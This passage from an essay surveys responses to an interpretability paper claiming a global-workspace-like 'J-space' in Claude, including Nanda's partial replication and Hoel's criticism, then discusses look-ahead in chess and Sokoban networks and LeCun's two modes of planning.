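Anthropic published several invited responses together in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious. They separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

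1. Some representations in the model are available for report and reasoning, and others aren't.
2. The available ones form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects.
3. The stream is a workspace as the theory describes it, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting to all of them.

They find the evidence strong for the first claim and suggestive for the second. Perhaps some contents are available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, and the two kinds hardly interact. The lens would pick up both, since it selects whatever affects later words.

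The best evidence for shared machinery comes from attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues picked out the 1% that seemed best at carrying J-space contents. When they switched these off, the rate at which the model could report a concept researchers had planted in it fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads caused no similar drop. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads were chosen by their average performance, so each might carry only a fragment of the J-space.

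On the third claim, the Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules outside the J-space. Parallel modules are the first of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's four conditions, so by that standard it remains undecided whether Claude has a workspace. To the extent that the results show a workspace, Butlin and his co-authors take them as evidence of access consciousness, but they remain very uncertain about experience.

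Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is convinced that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. Nanda's commentary includes a replication on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping contents weakly affected what the model reported, and the experiments with several languages worked. But in two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so those results don't show that the model used the intermediate step. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed to replicate.

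Nanda thinks the failures could be due to Qwen's weaker abilities or to mistakes in the replication. Even so, planned rhymes and silent arithmetic are the closest things to planning in the original paper, and the evidence for them comes mostly from Anthropic's own models.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is much more critical, calling the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026). According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also argues that the researchers dropped most of what defines a global workspace and kept only "things that naturally go along with reportability". He also objects that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the data.

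Gurnee and colleagues concede the last two points in their paper. The charge of watering down the theory also has some force, given the missing modules. Calling the work unfalsifiable would be fair if the paper claimed that the J-space tracks experience, which it doesn't, but its claims about function can be tested. The model could have continued in French after the swap, or kept giving the number of legs on a spider, and some of the predictions did fail when Nanda tested them on another model.

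### Policies that look ahead

Researchers have found clearer signs of look-ahead in networks that play games. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a policy network with a search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network alone, which proposes a move in one pass. They replaced its activations on single squares with activations from a slightly different position. In some puzzles, the squares where this most affected the network's output included the destination of a move it would likely play on its next turn, after the opponent's reply. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple probe could read this later move from the network with 92% accuracy. In 2025, Diogo Cruz reported that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it sometimes processes more than one line of play.

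Leela's policy learned partly by imitating the results of its own search, which is a way of compiling plans into a policy, so its look-ahead might be inherited from a real planner. That explanation doesn't work for a network studied by Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025), which learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone, with no planner to copy and no separate world model. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The researchers could read from the network's activations which way it was going to push each box, and watch it build these routes before acting. By changing the activations, they could make it take a longer route than it otherwise would have.

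Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Different groups of units represent different directions of movement. Connections in the network extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, and weaker routes die out. The network solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move.

This network doesn't fit LeCun's two modes very well. It acts by running a trained policy, as in Mode 1, but it compares possible routes inside that policy, which Mode 1 excludes. The definitions assume that search happens in a separate part of the agent, but a system can evidently do some planning without a separate planner.

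This kind of planning also doesn't seem to come with a workspace. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network handles each box separately and has no unified description of the whole situation. Its plans are stored in units devoted to movement, and nothing suggests that it could use them for anything else. Nobody has tested the network the way Gurnee's team tested Claude, so the conclusion that it lacks a workspace is a guess based on its structure.

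### Two separate questions

Whether a system searches through a separate world model is one question, and whether it has contents like those of a workspace is another. Systems from this section and earlier ones show all four combinations:

| | Workspace-like contents | No sign of a workspace |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches through a separate world model** | Shanahan's robot | The controller that heats a tank |
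| **No separate world model** | Claude Sonnet 4.5, if the Anthropic results hold up | The cart with the policy `A(s) = 2 - s`, and probably the Sokoban network |

If Claude belongs where the table puts it, a system that LeCun classes as System 1 has contents that it can report, hold in mind and reason with. Even if it doesn't, the definition of a Mode 1 policy doesn't rule out such contents. A policy can be a very large network whose early layers can make a result available to many later operations before the network produces an action.

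The Spanish passage also shows why the modes are a poor guide to access. Claude uses the J-space to name the language but not to continue the passage. The same network produces both answers one token at a time, and LeCun would put both in Mode 1. Mode 1 therefore includes both kinds of processing that Dehaene and Naccache distinguish, accessible and automatic.
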